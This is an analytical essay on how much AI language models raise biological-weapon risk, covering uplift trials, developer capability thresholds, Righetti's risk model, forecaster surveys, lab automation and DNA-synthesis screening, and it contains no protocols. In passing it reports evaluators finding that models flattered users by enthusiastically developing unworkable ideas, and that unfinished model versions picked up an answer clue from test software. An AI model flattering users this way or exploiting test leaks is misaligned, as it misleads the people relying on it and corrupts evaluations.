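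Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 pointed the other way. Participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Because scores could not exceed 100%, the group without the model must have averaged below 40%. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as eight to ten people, so the second decimal place suggests much more precision than the trial could provide. The score also measured the quality of a written plan, so it doesn't show how much the model would increase the number of successful attacks.

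Newer models soon made that trial obsolete as well. In a trial Anthropic ran later in 2025, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as similar biologists who worked without the model. This multiple is smaller than the earlier one, but the task was different and experts probably start from a higher score, so it doesn't show that the newer model was less helpful. Anthropic has since run further trials with its Mythos models.

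The British government's AI Security Institute has tested whether models can write protocols, which are closer to practical instructions than an outline plan is. In December 2025, Hindustan Times reports, it found that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria. That goes well beyond the results of 2024 and supports the view that models can supply many of the missing facts. But experience at the Soviet production plants shows that a complete protocol may not be enough.

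### Flaws that experts found in the plans

In Anthropic's trials, biologists with doctorates who used Mythos and Opus models worked much faster than those with only the internet, and experts judged their protocols for complex virology experiments to be better. But according to Hindustan Times, every protocol contained critical errors that would have made a real experiment fail.

In another exercise, biologists used Mythos to plan a catastrophic attack, and evaluators judged even the best plans flawed. One evaluator thought some of the model's suggestions would have guaranteed failure. The evaluators also found that Anthropic's models tended to flatter the user. When an expert proposed an unworkable idea, they often developed it enthusiastically instead of advising against it. A novice would be even less likely than an expert to notice that the idea was unworkable.

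These findings are good evidence against claims that a model can already produce a working plan. They are weaker evidence that models make no difference, because fewer errors can matter even when every plan still has some. In Anthropic's virology trial, experts using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. If errors occurred independently and at random, about one plan in 740 would have no critical errors with Opus 4.6, compared with about one in 74 with Mythos Preview. The evaluators would almost certainly have seen no plan without critical errors in either group, even though such plans would be ten times as common with Mythos Preview.

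The calculation is only an illustration, because real errors tend to cluster and some are easier to fix than others. A critical error in a first draft also need not end a project. An expert might notice the error when a step fails, fix it and continue, whereas a novice might not work out what went wrong. The same written plan could therefore be worth much more to the expert than to the novice.

SecureBio's specialists concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift on tasks with potential for misuse, but that it still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. They based this opinion on using the model, without a comparison group. SecureBio thought that GPT-5.5's refusals to give practical details probably limited its help to novices, but that experienced people might still get useful high-level guidance.

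### How developers set their ratings

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for biological and chemical capability. A model is "High" if it could give novices meaningful help creating known severe threats. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High since July 2025.

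OpenAI based GPT-6 Astra's High rating partly on four tests of laboratory knowledge, alongside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful help from the model), external testing and earlier laboratory studies. A model may know an answer it declines to give, so OpenAI calculates an adjusted score that counts refusals as correct answers, which makes that score an upper limit.

| What the model had to do | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
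|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the VCT's virology questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correct errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Answer multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correct errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI reports that Astra passed three of the four thresholds. On the unadjusted scores it passed only two, because it refused many questions on tacit knowledge. The thresholds are high by human standards. Three are set at the score that only about one expert in five exceeded, and the fourth is the score obtained by using the experts' most common answer to each question.

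The test of tacit knowledge mainly covers unpublished advice, with questions whose answers people usually learn by trying a procedure or from someone who has. A perfect score would not show whether a novice could carry out that advice.

Two of the four tests may also have become too easy to be useful, and OpenAI is considering retiring them. Once every new model exceeds a test's threshold, the test can no longer show which models are more helpful. New models will then keep receiving a high rating, whatever their effect in practice, unless OpenAI gives other evidence more weight. OpenAI calls the rating precautionary and says that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

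Astra did not reach OpenAI's current threshold for Critical capability on any of four tests, which ask the model to predict the results of biological experiments. It came close on one, scoring 0.53 where the threshold was 0.60, but was well short on the others. OpenAI describes the thresholds as preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test after finding that some unfinished versions of the model had picked up a clue to the answers from a label in the test software. Test scores can overstate a model's capability because of flaws like this, or understate it because the model refuses to answer.

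Anthropic uses similar but not identical thresholds. CB-1 covers help with chemical or biological weapons that already exist, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not reached CB-2, though it said this second judgement was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. Anthropic thinks the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but acknowledges uncertainty.

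### "Cannot rule out" and "has shown"

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 says that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would provide the level of help that the company's policy was meant to guard against. Anthropic therefore released the model with stricter safeguards (ASL-3). OpenAI and Google also strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out such help. News reports and policy papers sometimes present these statements as a finding that the models do enable novices to build weapons, which none of the companies had demonstrated.

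A company can sensibly add safeguards without such a demonstration. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that its model doubles novices' success rate and an 80% chance that the model makes no difference. If a successful attack would be catastrophic, the 20% chance is reason enough to act. But the expected success rate is only 1.2 times what it would be without the model. An analyst who takes the safeguards as evidence of a doubling and uses a factor of two will overstate the expected number of successes by two-thirds.

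A finding of "cannot rule out" is more worrying if the test was capable of ruling the effect out. A trial with ten people could hardly exclude even a large effect, so it would probably produce the same finding for a useless model. The finding is also more worrying when the model has outscored every expert on several tests, because at least one obstacle that might have stopped a novice is then less certain to do so. Even then, it doesn't show how many more novices would succeed.

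A statement that a model has not crossed a threshold should be read with the same care. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below Critical depends on provisional thresholds for a few indirect tests, and Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 was close. Neither shows that the model gives experts no uplift.

Anthropic says it believes Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced actors, which is a stronger statement than "cannot rule out". But the published trials with experts measured written work. No public trial appears to have compared experts with and without a model in a laboratory, so it isn't known how much of the advantage a model gives them on paper would carry over to lab work.

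## From success rates to the yearly risk of an attack

To turn a success rate into a yearly risk, an analyst also has to estimate how many people try each year and how much harm a success would do. The fullest public attempt is Righetti's model for GovAI. It covers only the threat of a lone actor making a known virus and starting an epidemic. Because it leaves out toxins, anthrax, organised groups and states, Righetti suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from capable models.

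### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti divides potential attackers into three types and estimates six numbers for each. The first is the number of people of that type who could afford the equipment. The laboratory success rate is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody tried to stop them. The operational success rate is the share of those people who would also succeed at everything else, including obtaining materials, avoiding the police and releasing the virus. The other three numbers are the share who would try for at least a month in a given year, the chance that a released virus kills more than 10,000 people, and the number of deaths if it does.

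| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success rate | 20%, or 40% with AI | 1%, or 11% with AI | 0.1%, or 1% with AI |
| Operational success rate | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03, or 0.06 with AI | 0.01, or 0.02 with AI |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
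| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The body of the study defines operational success correctly, but the summary table labels it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", which is the opposite of what the number means. A reader who redoes the multiplication and trusts that label would subtract the summary's figures from 100% and get a yearly risk of 2.4% with AI, more than twice the published result.

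The evidence for the six numbers varies greatly in quality. Statistics on degrees and wealth give a fair idea of how many people of each type there are, but there is very little data on how many would try. Righetti uses a count of about two science graduates in 30 years who pursued an unconventional weapon and might have switched to an epidemic virus, which gives 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. The rate for plots to kill American presidents is about 0.1 per million. He chose 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. He gave biologists a rate ten times as high, partly because they are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed.

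Multiplying the model's number of people by the share who would try gives about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide, three-quarters of them by people in the least trained group. START's database lists 48 individuals who pursued any biological agent between 1990 and 2024, or about 1.4 a year, even with toxins included. The model therefore fits the record only if most attempts never become public. Specialists' estimates of unreported ricin cases suggest that this is possible, but if the record is more complete than Righetti thinks, his rate of attempts is too high.

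About 0.3% of the assumed attempts would end in the release of a virus, or one release roughly every 125 years. One in five releases would cause an epidemic.

### From 0.15% to about 1% a year

The hypothetical AI scenario assumes that a randomised trial has found that models enable an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make a virus within three months. It also assumes that models help people write attack plans that a panel of security experts would rate as satisfactory. Righetti still leaves the operational success rate unchanged, on the assumption discussed earlier that the newcomers would be less able. The estimates don't account for any new safeguards.

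In this scenario the number of people able to carry out an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and the expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. (An abstract of Righetti's study on GovAI's website gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% for the same scenario, so people who quote his work may cite different figures.)

Both estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for the yearly chance runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to about 13% with it. Much of the uncertainty is about how many people would try and whether a virus would spread. This affects both estimates alike, so the overlap between the intervals is not evidence that the risk might stay the same. If attempts are ten times rarer than Righetti thinks, both estimates fall by a factor of ten, and the estimated rise is still sevenfold.

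Multiplying the values in the table gives 0.16% and 1.13%, close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%, which are medians from 100,000 simulations in which the inputs varied over their ranges. The gap is larger for deaths, since a 0.15% yearly chance of 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, nearly twice the published 2,000. The published figure is lower because it is the median of the simulations, whereas the 2.5 million is closer to an average, which rare but enormous epidemics pull up.

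This difference matters because Righetti calls the medians, 2,000 and 14,000, "expected deaths." An expected value is an average, which here is much higher. If the results are as lopsided as their published intervals suggest, the average is roughly four times the median, or about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. A government comparing this risk with others should use the average, because it accounts for the small chance that the risk is far greater than the middle estimate.

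The average death toll depends heavily on the worst cases. In most of the sources that Righetti compared, the average epidemic kills between 1 million and 4.5 million people. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. In a second scenario, AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year, mainly because Righetti assumes that each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

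### More skill or more attempts?

Better skills account for only part of the sevenfold rise. Righetti also doubles the share of science graduates and others who would try, because more people might attempt the work if they knew AI had made success much more likely. He leaves the biologists' share unchanged. The calculation below applies his changes one at a time, using the values in the table above.

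| Changes included | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Multiple of the risk without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 1 |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% | 3.0 |
| Biologists' laboratory success also rises, from 20% to 40% | 0.59% | 3.7 |
| Others' laboratory success also rises, from 0.1% to 1% | 0.68% | 4.3 |
| Twice as many graduates and others also try | 1.13% | 7.1 |

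If the share who try stays the same, the risk rises to 0.68% instead of 1.13%. Nearly half of the added risk therefore depends on the assumption that more people would try. (Scaled to match the published medians, the risk with that share held fixed would be just over 0.6%.)

The extra attempts raise the risk so much because they come from people who have also become more capable. Doubling the attempts without a gain in skill would raise the risk only from 0.16% to 0.20%. Righetti found the same interaction for science graduates. Raising only their laboratory success rate, to about 10%, left the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising only the share who try, to one per million, left it below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000.

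A doubling is plausible, since difficulty probably deters some people, but nobody has measured this effect, and it could be much larger or smaller.

The ten-point gain that a trial could measure accounts for only a threefold rise. The rest of the sevenfold rise comes from Righetti's judgements about how much a model that helped science graduates would also help biologists and less trained people, and about how many more people would try. Those judgements are reasonable, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole sevenfold rise to the ten-point gain.

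### The reviewers' lower estimates

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate for the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% without AI (range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (range 0.1% to 3.3%). Their median estimate for deaths per year was 2,000 without AI and 8,000 with it. The reviewers put the risk lower than Righetti did, but they expected AI to multiply it by nearly as much.

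The specialists' median estimate of the number of people able to carry out an attack rose from 75,000 to 350,000 with AI, less than fivefold, while Righetti's rose elevenfold. Both groups also thought the chance of a release becoming an epidemic would vary with the attacker's training, whereas Righetti used 20% for everyone. If the chance were 10% for science graduates and others, the risk in the AI scenario would fall from 1.13% to 0.68%, the same reduction as from holding the number of attempts fixed.

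The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and figures before they gave their own estimates, so his numbers may have influenced theirs. That makes their broad agreement with him weaker support for his estimates. He did try to choose specialists with differing views, including Vogel, whose work on tacit knowledge came up earlier. The reviewers also disagreed widely with each other, which the medians don't show. For several parameters, one reviewer's 90% range lay entirely above another's, so at least one of the two ranges must miss the true value.

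The medians also need not be consistent with one another. The specialists' median chance of an epidemic tripled in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of yearly deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. This can happen because a different person may give the middle answer to each question. Small differences between Righetti's figures and the reviewers' therefore mean little.

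### A larger survey of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%.

This figure and Righetti's 0.15% measure different risks. The survey covered epidemics caused by anyone, including states and organised groups, but its death threshold was ten times as high. The two sources also aren't independent, because Righetti helped conduct the survey and used its answers to estimate how many people could succeed in a laboratory.

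The participants also estimated the yearly risk if models reached various levels of ability. The median expert put it at 1.5%, five times the baseline, if a model matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected a model to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

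A later survey by the same institute is evidence against a current yearly risk of 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) covers 77 forecasters whom the institute surveyed some months after o3's result. Their median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, although this question was if anything broader than the earlier one, because it also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

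People asked to imagine a model matching top virologists may also have imagined that AI had become much more useful in the laboratory. If so, their forecast no longer applied when a model reached that test score early, without the laboratory improvement. Another explanation is that the second group paid too little attention to the test result, in which case 0.3% was too low. The surveys can't show which explanation is right, because different people took part in each.

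The median expert in the first survey also put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That forecast is lower than the one for a high score on a written test, even though that ability would be a far more drastic change. The answers are better evidence that experts expect more capable models to increase the risk than of how fast the risk would grow.

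The experts lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% if two safeguards were in place. Developers would keep their models on their own servers and protect them against attempts to get round their restrictions, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. On these figures, the two safeguards together would remove nearly nine-tenths of the added risk.

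In Righetti's model, restrictions on AI models can at most remove the help that those models add, while checks on orders would lower the operational success rate and so also reduce the risk from people who never use an AI model. The experts who forecast 0.4% assumed that developers kept control of their models, so the forecast gives little reassurance where anyone can download a capable one.

### Many novices or a few experts?

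The model has about 133 science graduates for every trained biologist, so raising the laboratory success rate by one percentage point in each group enables 200,000 more graduates to make a virus, compared with 1,500 more biologists. This is the main argument for worrying about novices, even though each one remains unlikely to succeed.

But most capable people would never attack anyone. Science graduates outnumber biologists 133 to 1, but Righetti assumes they are less than half as likely to get past the other obstacles and a tenth as likely to try. Raising graduates' chance of laboratory success by one percentage point therefore adds only about five times as much risk as doing the same for biologists. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises by about 0.03 percentage points for graduates and about 0.006 for biologists.

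The comparison reverses if AI multiplies everyone's success rate by the same factor. Doubling the biologists' laboratory success rate adds 0.12 points to the yearly risk, while doubling the graduates' rate adds only 0.03, because their rate rises only from 1% to 2%. Novices therefore add more risk than experts only if AI multiplies their success rate by a much larger factor. Righetti assumes this, multiplying the graduates' rate by eleven and the biologists' by two.

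People who worry more about experts can point out that experts need less help, can recognise a language model's mistakes and already account for about three-quarters of the risk in Righetti's risk model. The three-quarters figure depends on how often biologists would try, which is one of the least certain numbers in the study. Righetti's range is 0.03 to 3 attempts per million biologists a year. The results below include all his assumed gains in skill but no increase in attempts.

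| Attempts per million biologists a year | Yearly risk without AI | Biologists' share of that risk | Yearly risk with AI | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.05% | 22% | 0.47% | 8.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.16% | 74% | 0.68% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 97% | 2.8% | 2.3 |

If biologists rarely try, most of the present risk comes from less trained people, and AI increases the total risk almost ninefold from a low starting point. If biologists try often, the same gains in skill from AI only slightly more than double the risk, but they add almost four times as many percentage points as in the first case. Two analysts could therefore agree about how much AI helps each type of person and still disagree about which type developers should worry about.

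The model may also overestimate the ability of the novices who try. It assumes that a science graduate who wants to start an epidemic is as able as the average science graduate, but Righetti reports that studies have found many lone terrorists to be incompetent and prone to practical mistakes. The model could instead underestimate ability if the graduates most likely to try are those with good reason to think they would succeed. A degree is only a rough measure of ability, and Righetti suggests that future models could group people by wealth or initiative instead.

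### What the bench results change

The 2025 bench trial provides evidence about one of the six numbers, the laboratory success rate of people with little training. The AI scenario requires this rate to rise by ten percentage points, and the trial's results excluded a gain that large. The trial's tasks were simpler than making a virus, but if they are a guide to that harder work, mid-2025 models did not meet the scenario's first condition.

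Only the ratio between the success rates of the trial's two groups belongs in the model. Replacing Righetti's 1% for science graduates with the internet group's 6.6% would double the estimated risk without AI, but only because the trial's tasks were easier. The trial's pooled estimate is that AI multiplies success rates by 1.4. If it did so for both less trained groups, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.18%. The full range for the three core tasks runs from a fall of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold gain, which would put the yearly chance between 0.13% and 0.23%.

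Even the largest benefit in that range would raise the risk by only about 40%, because most of the modeled risk comes from biologists, whom the trial did not study. Doubling the biologists' laboratory success would raise the risk by 74%. On Righetti's central estimates, a laboratory trial with trained biologists could change the estimate of current risk more than another trial with novices, unless newer language models help novices far more than the 2025 models did.

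Forecasters in the second survey reacted to the trial in a way that broadly fits the model. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues note that the forecasters made much larger cuts to their estimates of what novices could do.

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the model group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. Their median forecast of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the forecast risk. Similarly, in Righetti's model, multiplying the laboratory success of science graduates and others by five while holding everything else fixed doubles the yearly chance of an epidemic. This agreement is some evidence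 that the forecasters were reasoning consistently, but it doesn't show that the forecasts or the model are right.

The forecasters did not expect such a large gain soon. Their median forecast for novices with models was a success rate of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. That agreement is surprisingly close, because the first trial's results were consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13% for the group with models, and newer models may differ from the ones it tested. The forecasters had seen one another's earlier answers, which may have made their forecasts more alike.

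The trial also gives some reason to doubt specialists' estimates of what novices can do. Virologists expected 30% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks, while superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups of forecasters were small and that one trial can't settle who forecasts better. But Righetti's 1% for science graduates rests partly on specialists' judgement. If specialists tend to overestimate novices, the true figure is lower, and a model would have to multiply it by more than eleven to add ten percentage points.

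A bench trial cannot measure how many people would try, how many the police would catch, or whether a released virus would spread. Even if trials established every laboratory success rate exactly, uncertainty about the share of biologists who would try could alone put the yearly risk without AI between 0.05% and 1.2%. Righetti expects this part of the uncertainty to be harder to reduce than most, though government agencies with access to unpublished information may be able to narrow it.

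## Developments that could make the historical rate a poor guide

A base rate reflects the conditions under which past attempts took place. Almost all recorded attempts predate capable language models, laboratories that customers run remotely through software, and enforceable screening of synthetic DNA orders. Such changes can affect how skilled the people making attempts are, how many tries they get, how likely someone is to stop them, or how many people try. An analyst who can tell which of these has changed can adjust that figure and keep the rest of the estimate.

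The changes can also cancel out. If better models doubled a trained biologist's chance of success in the laboratory and new checks on suppliers halved the chance of success outside it, the risk from biologists would stay the same.

### Machines that do the handwork

Automation could reduce the need for practice, which would weaken the main argument against large uplift, that advice cannot replace practice. In work published in February 2026, OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a cloud laboratory supplied by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Robots there carry out experiments that customers specify through software. The aim was to make a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply, using a mixture of cell components instead of living cells.

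In the procedure described in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The cost per gram of protein fell to 40% below the best previous result. The technical paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports a 27% higher yield. If both figures describe the same mixture, a litre of it cost about 24% less, and the higher yield accounts for the rest of the saving.

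According to the technical paper, the automated system designed and ran the experiments, analysed the data and formed new hypotheses. But people had to handle reagents and improve protocols, and OpenAI acknowledges that some practical details of laboratory work need experienced operators. The model beat the previous best only after the researchers gave it a computer, a web browser and relevant papers, and it then took three rounds and two months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. That is fair, since the work covered only one protein and one production system.

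This is good evidence that a model can improve a working procedure when robots can repeat it cheaply and measure the result, but much weaker evidence that a model could help a beginner get an unfamiliar procedure to work. The 36,000 mixtures were variations on a single reaction, not 36,000 attempts at a whole project.

Even so, automation could change the historical rate greatly if it spread to harder work. Someone with a 0.1% chance of success per try would have about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in a thousand. Automation could also increase the maximum uplift. In the earlier example, where half of all attempts got past a lack of facts and a tenth of those got past a lack of skill, advice that supplied only facts would raise the success rate from 1% to 2%. If a machine also did all the handwork, the rate would be 20%, because only the other obstacles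 would remain. If only one person in ten had such a machine and the rest had only the advice, the average would be 3.8%.

Even if words don't convey manual skill, a model connected to robots could add more than a sceptic expects. Access limits this effect, however, because companies run cloud laboratories and their staff can see what customers ask for. Using one might therefore increase the chance of being stopped.

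### Better advice, images and agents

More accurate models would affect only some of the failures in the 2025 bench trial. On the DNA task, 48% of the people with models who requested materials had a workable plan, and 41% of those succeeded at the bench, so 20% succeeded overall. If better advice gave 90% a workable plan and the bench success rate stayed at 41%, 37% would succeed overall. If the bench success rate also rose, to 60%, 54% would succeed overall. The accuracy that Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2026 models is relevant mainly to planning.

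Guidance based on photographs or video could also improve the practical work, because a model would no longer depend on a novice to notice and describe a problem. The 2025 trial barely tested this, because many participants never uploaded a photograph. The Los Alamos pilot tried video, but with an older model whose instructions included pressing a button that did not exist. No one has measured how much current models could help in this way.

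An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions instead of waiting for each question. GPT-5 did this when it chose successive rounds of experiments at Ginkgo. An agent could help people who ask poor questions, and might keep some people from giving up. But it can act on its own mistakes. OpenAI had software check every design before Ginkgo's robots ran it, to reject experiments that looked plausible in text but that the machines could not perform. A novice working alone would have no such check on instructions he had to carry out by hand.

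### Help for trained people

Trained people may gain more than novices from the same model, but the public trials with experts appear to have measured only written work, not success in a laboratory. The Ginkgo experiment doesn't show how much GPT-5 added to laboratory success either, because OpenAI compared the result with the best earlier one, not with what the same staff and robots could have achieved over the same period without the model.

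Experts differ so much in ability that researchers find it hard to say what one would achieve unaided. A reader commenting on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the 2025 trial, suggests that randomly assigning about 100 experts, perhaps recruited from large groups of doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, would probably solve this problem. Random assignment would make the comparison fair, but a trial of 100 people would still give an imprecise answer. If the true success rate rose from 20% to 40%, as Righetti assumes for biologists, a trial with 50 people in each group would detect the difference only a little more than half the time, and it would usually miss a rise from 20% to 30%.

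In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley proposes a different kind of study, in which bodies such as the American National Academies of Sciences would observe what scientists who use AI in their experiments can do with it, what problems they run into and how they solve them. Such a study would show which kinds of advice experts can use, but it would need a comparison group to show how much they would have achieved without AI.

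### Forty years of predictions about skill

Ouagrham-Gormley points out that since the 1980s, people have warned that one new technology after another, including synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing technique CRISPR, would let untrained people make biological weapons. She calls this the "de-skilling" narrative and regards the warnings about AI as largely a repetition of it.

The record considerably supports her view. Biological tools became far more powerful over those decades. If a lack of tools had been the main obstacle for attackers, one would expect more attempts, or more sophisticated ones. Instead, START's data show fewer ideologically motivated plots and attacks with unconventional weapons since about 2000, and every biological attack or attempted attack since 2011 has used a toxin. The major attacks that many of Lugar's respondents and the congressional commission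 expected did not come, so someone who had discounted each warning would have made better forecasts than the people who issued them.

Ouagrham-Gormley argues that access to technology was never the main obstacle. In her view, analysts tend to study how a new tool helps with one early stage and then draw conclusions about the whole project. Even the American and Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through development. She adds that exaggerating threats also does harm, citing the expensive and ineffective biosecurity projects that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

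Her argument is a strong reason to distrust claims of large uplift that rest only on what a technology could do in principle, but it is weaker as a forecast. She names three technologies before AI. Even if they were independent and comparable trials, three failures would leave an upper bound of 63% on the chance that the next technology removes the need for expertise. The absence of an epidemic is also weak evidence. At Righetti's estimate of 0.15% a year, the chance of 40 years without one is 94%, so the risk could have risen severalfold to reach that level without anyone noticing. The continued use of toxins is better evidence because it concerns what people attempted, not only whether they succeeded on a huge scale.

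The absence of attacks also doesn't rule out that the older technologies reduced the need for skill. They may have made the work easier for many people who had no wish to hurt anyone.

### Are language models different?

Earlier technologies gave people better tools but left them to work out why an experiment had failed, which a language model can help with. Hindustan Times describes this kind of diagnosis as an essential skill that can't be learned from textbooks alone, and reports that models are helping with it. A model can also advise on many stages of a project, whereas a tool such as CRISPR helps with only a few. The objection that a new technology improves only one stage therefore applies less to language models, although people who get advice on every stage may still lack the skill to carry it out.

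Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that novices can't recognise a model's errors weakens as models improve. Better models do less to weaken her argument that a project depends on knowledge held by teams as well as individuals.

Jia and colleagues, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. If so, an attacker could manage without much of the expertise a state programme needs. Ouagrham-Gormley would answer that producing an agent is only the first step in making a weapon. Much of the disagreement is about how many of the steps an attacker must complete to be dangerous, and a trial of a few laboratory skills can't resolve that.

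More than half of the novices with only the internet learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks. If basic skills like this are enough, lack of skill explains less of why attacks have been so rare. The explanation would then have to be mainly other obstacles or how few people try, and a rise in the number who try could matter more than a model's effect on their skill.

Language models address a cause of failure that the earlier technologies mostly did not. That difference is enough to make the old pattern an unreliable guide, but the 2025 trial gives no clear evidence that the pattern has changed.

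### Measures that raise the barriers

Checks on orders of synthetic DNA have become stricter. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, private developers created screening software in the mid-2000s, and the American government first issued guidance in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice". On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that carries penalties and takes full effect in October 2027.

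The policy described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* requires anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with tools verified by NIST, the federal standards agency. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test both the suppliers and the screening tools, which is a stronger safeguard than letting companies vouch for themselves. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

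The policy's main limit is that it works through federal funding, so it does not bind the whole market. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would widen the coverage. A future administration could revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on available funding. Biosecurity experts gave the rules "tempered praise", according to a report in *Science* listed by Homeland Security Newswire. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy brief published before the new rules, suggests that American requirements could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

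Screening also affects people who never use a language model, so its effect needn't be large to matter. The 2025 trial's pooled estimate was that models multiply novices' success by 1.4. On Righetti's figures, cutting everyone's chance of getting past the obstacles outside the laboratory by about a tenth would cancel the added risk. Screening may also deter people from trying. GEN's June 2026 *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* argues that knowing an order can be traced "deters misuse". That is plausible for someone who wants to avoid arrest, but nobody has measured this effect.

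Companies try to limit the help their models give with bioweapons by training them to refuse dangerous requests, adding filters and watching for misuse. Some also give vetted researchers wider access than the public. If a model would otherwise multiply novices' success rate by 1.4 and safeguards withheld half of the gain, the multiple would be 1.2. Even perfect safeguards would not lower the success rate below what it would be without the model, and they work only where the company keeps control of the model.

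Britain has announced a programme that would help mainly after a biological agent has been released. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports £165 million in funding, with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly as credit for using their models. According to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will be an independent non-profit and will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

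Neither task would do much to stop someone from making an agent, but they could reduce the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did. Lowering that chance from 20% to 15% would cut the yearly risk of an epidemic by a quarter, however much help models gave attackers. But Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that details of the lab's remit and operations had yet to emerge, so it is too early to lower any estimate on the lab's account.

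### Signs that the estimate needs revising

| Development | Observable sign | Figure to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory automation | Beginners complete unfamiliar, harmless projects in an automated laboratory without expert staff stepping in | Skill and number of tries |
| More accurate models | Novices with current models clearly outperform an internet-only group in a new bench trial | Skill |
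| Guidance from images | Well over 41% of novices with a workable plan succeed at the bench | Skill |
| Models acting as agents | Novices with an agent complete more rounds of work, or fewer of them give up | Number of tries |
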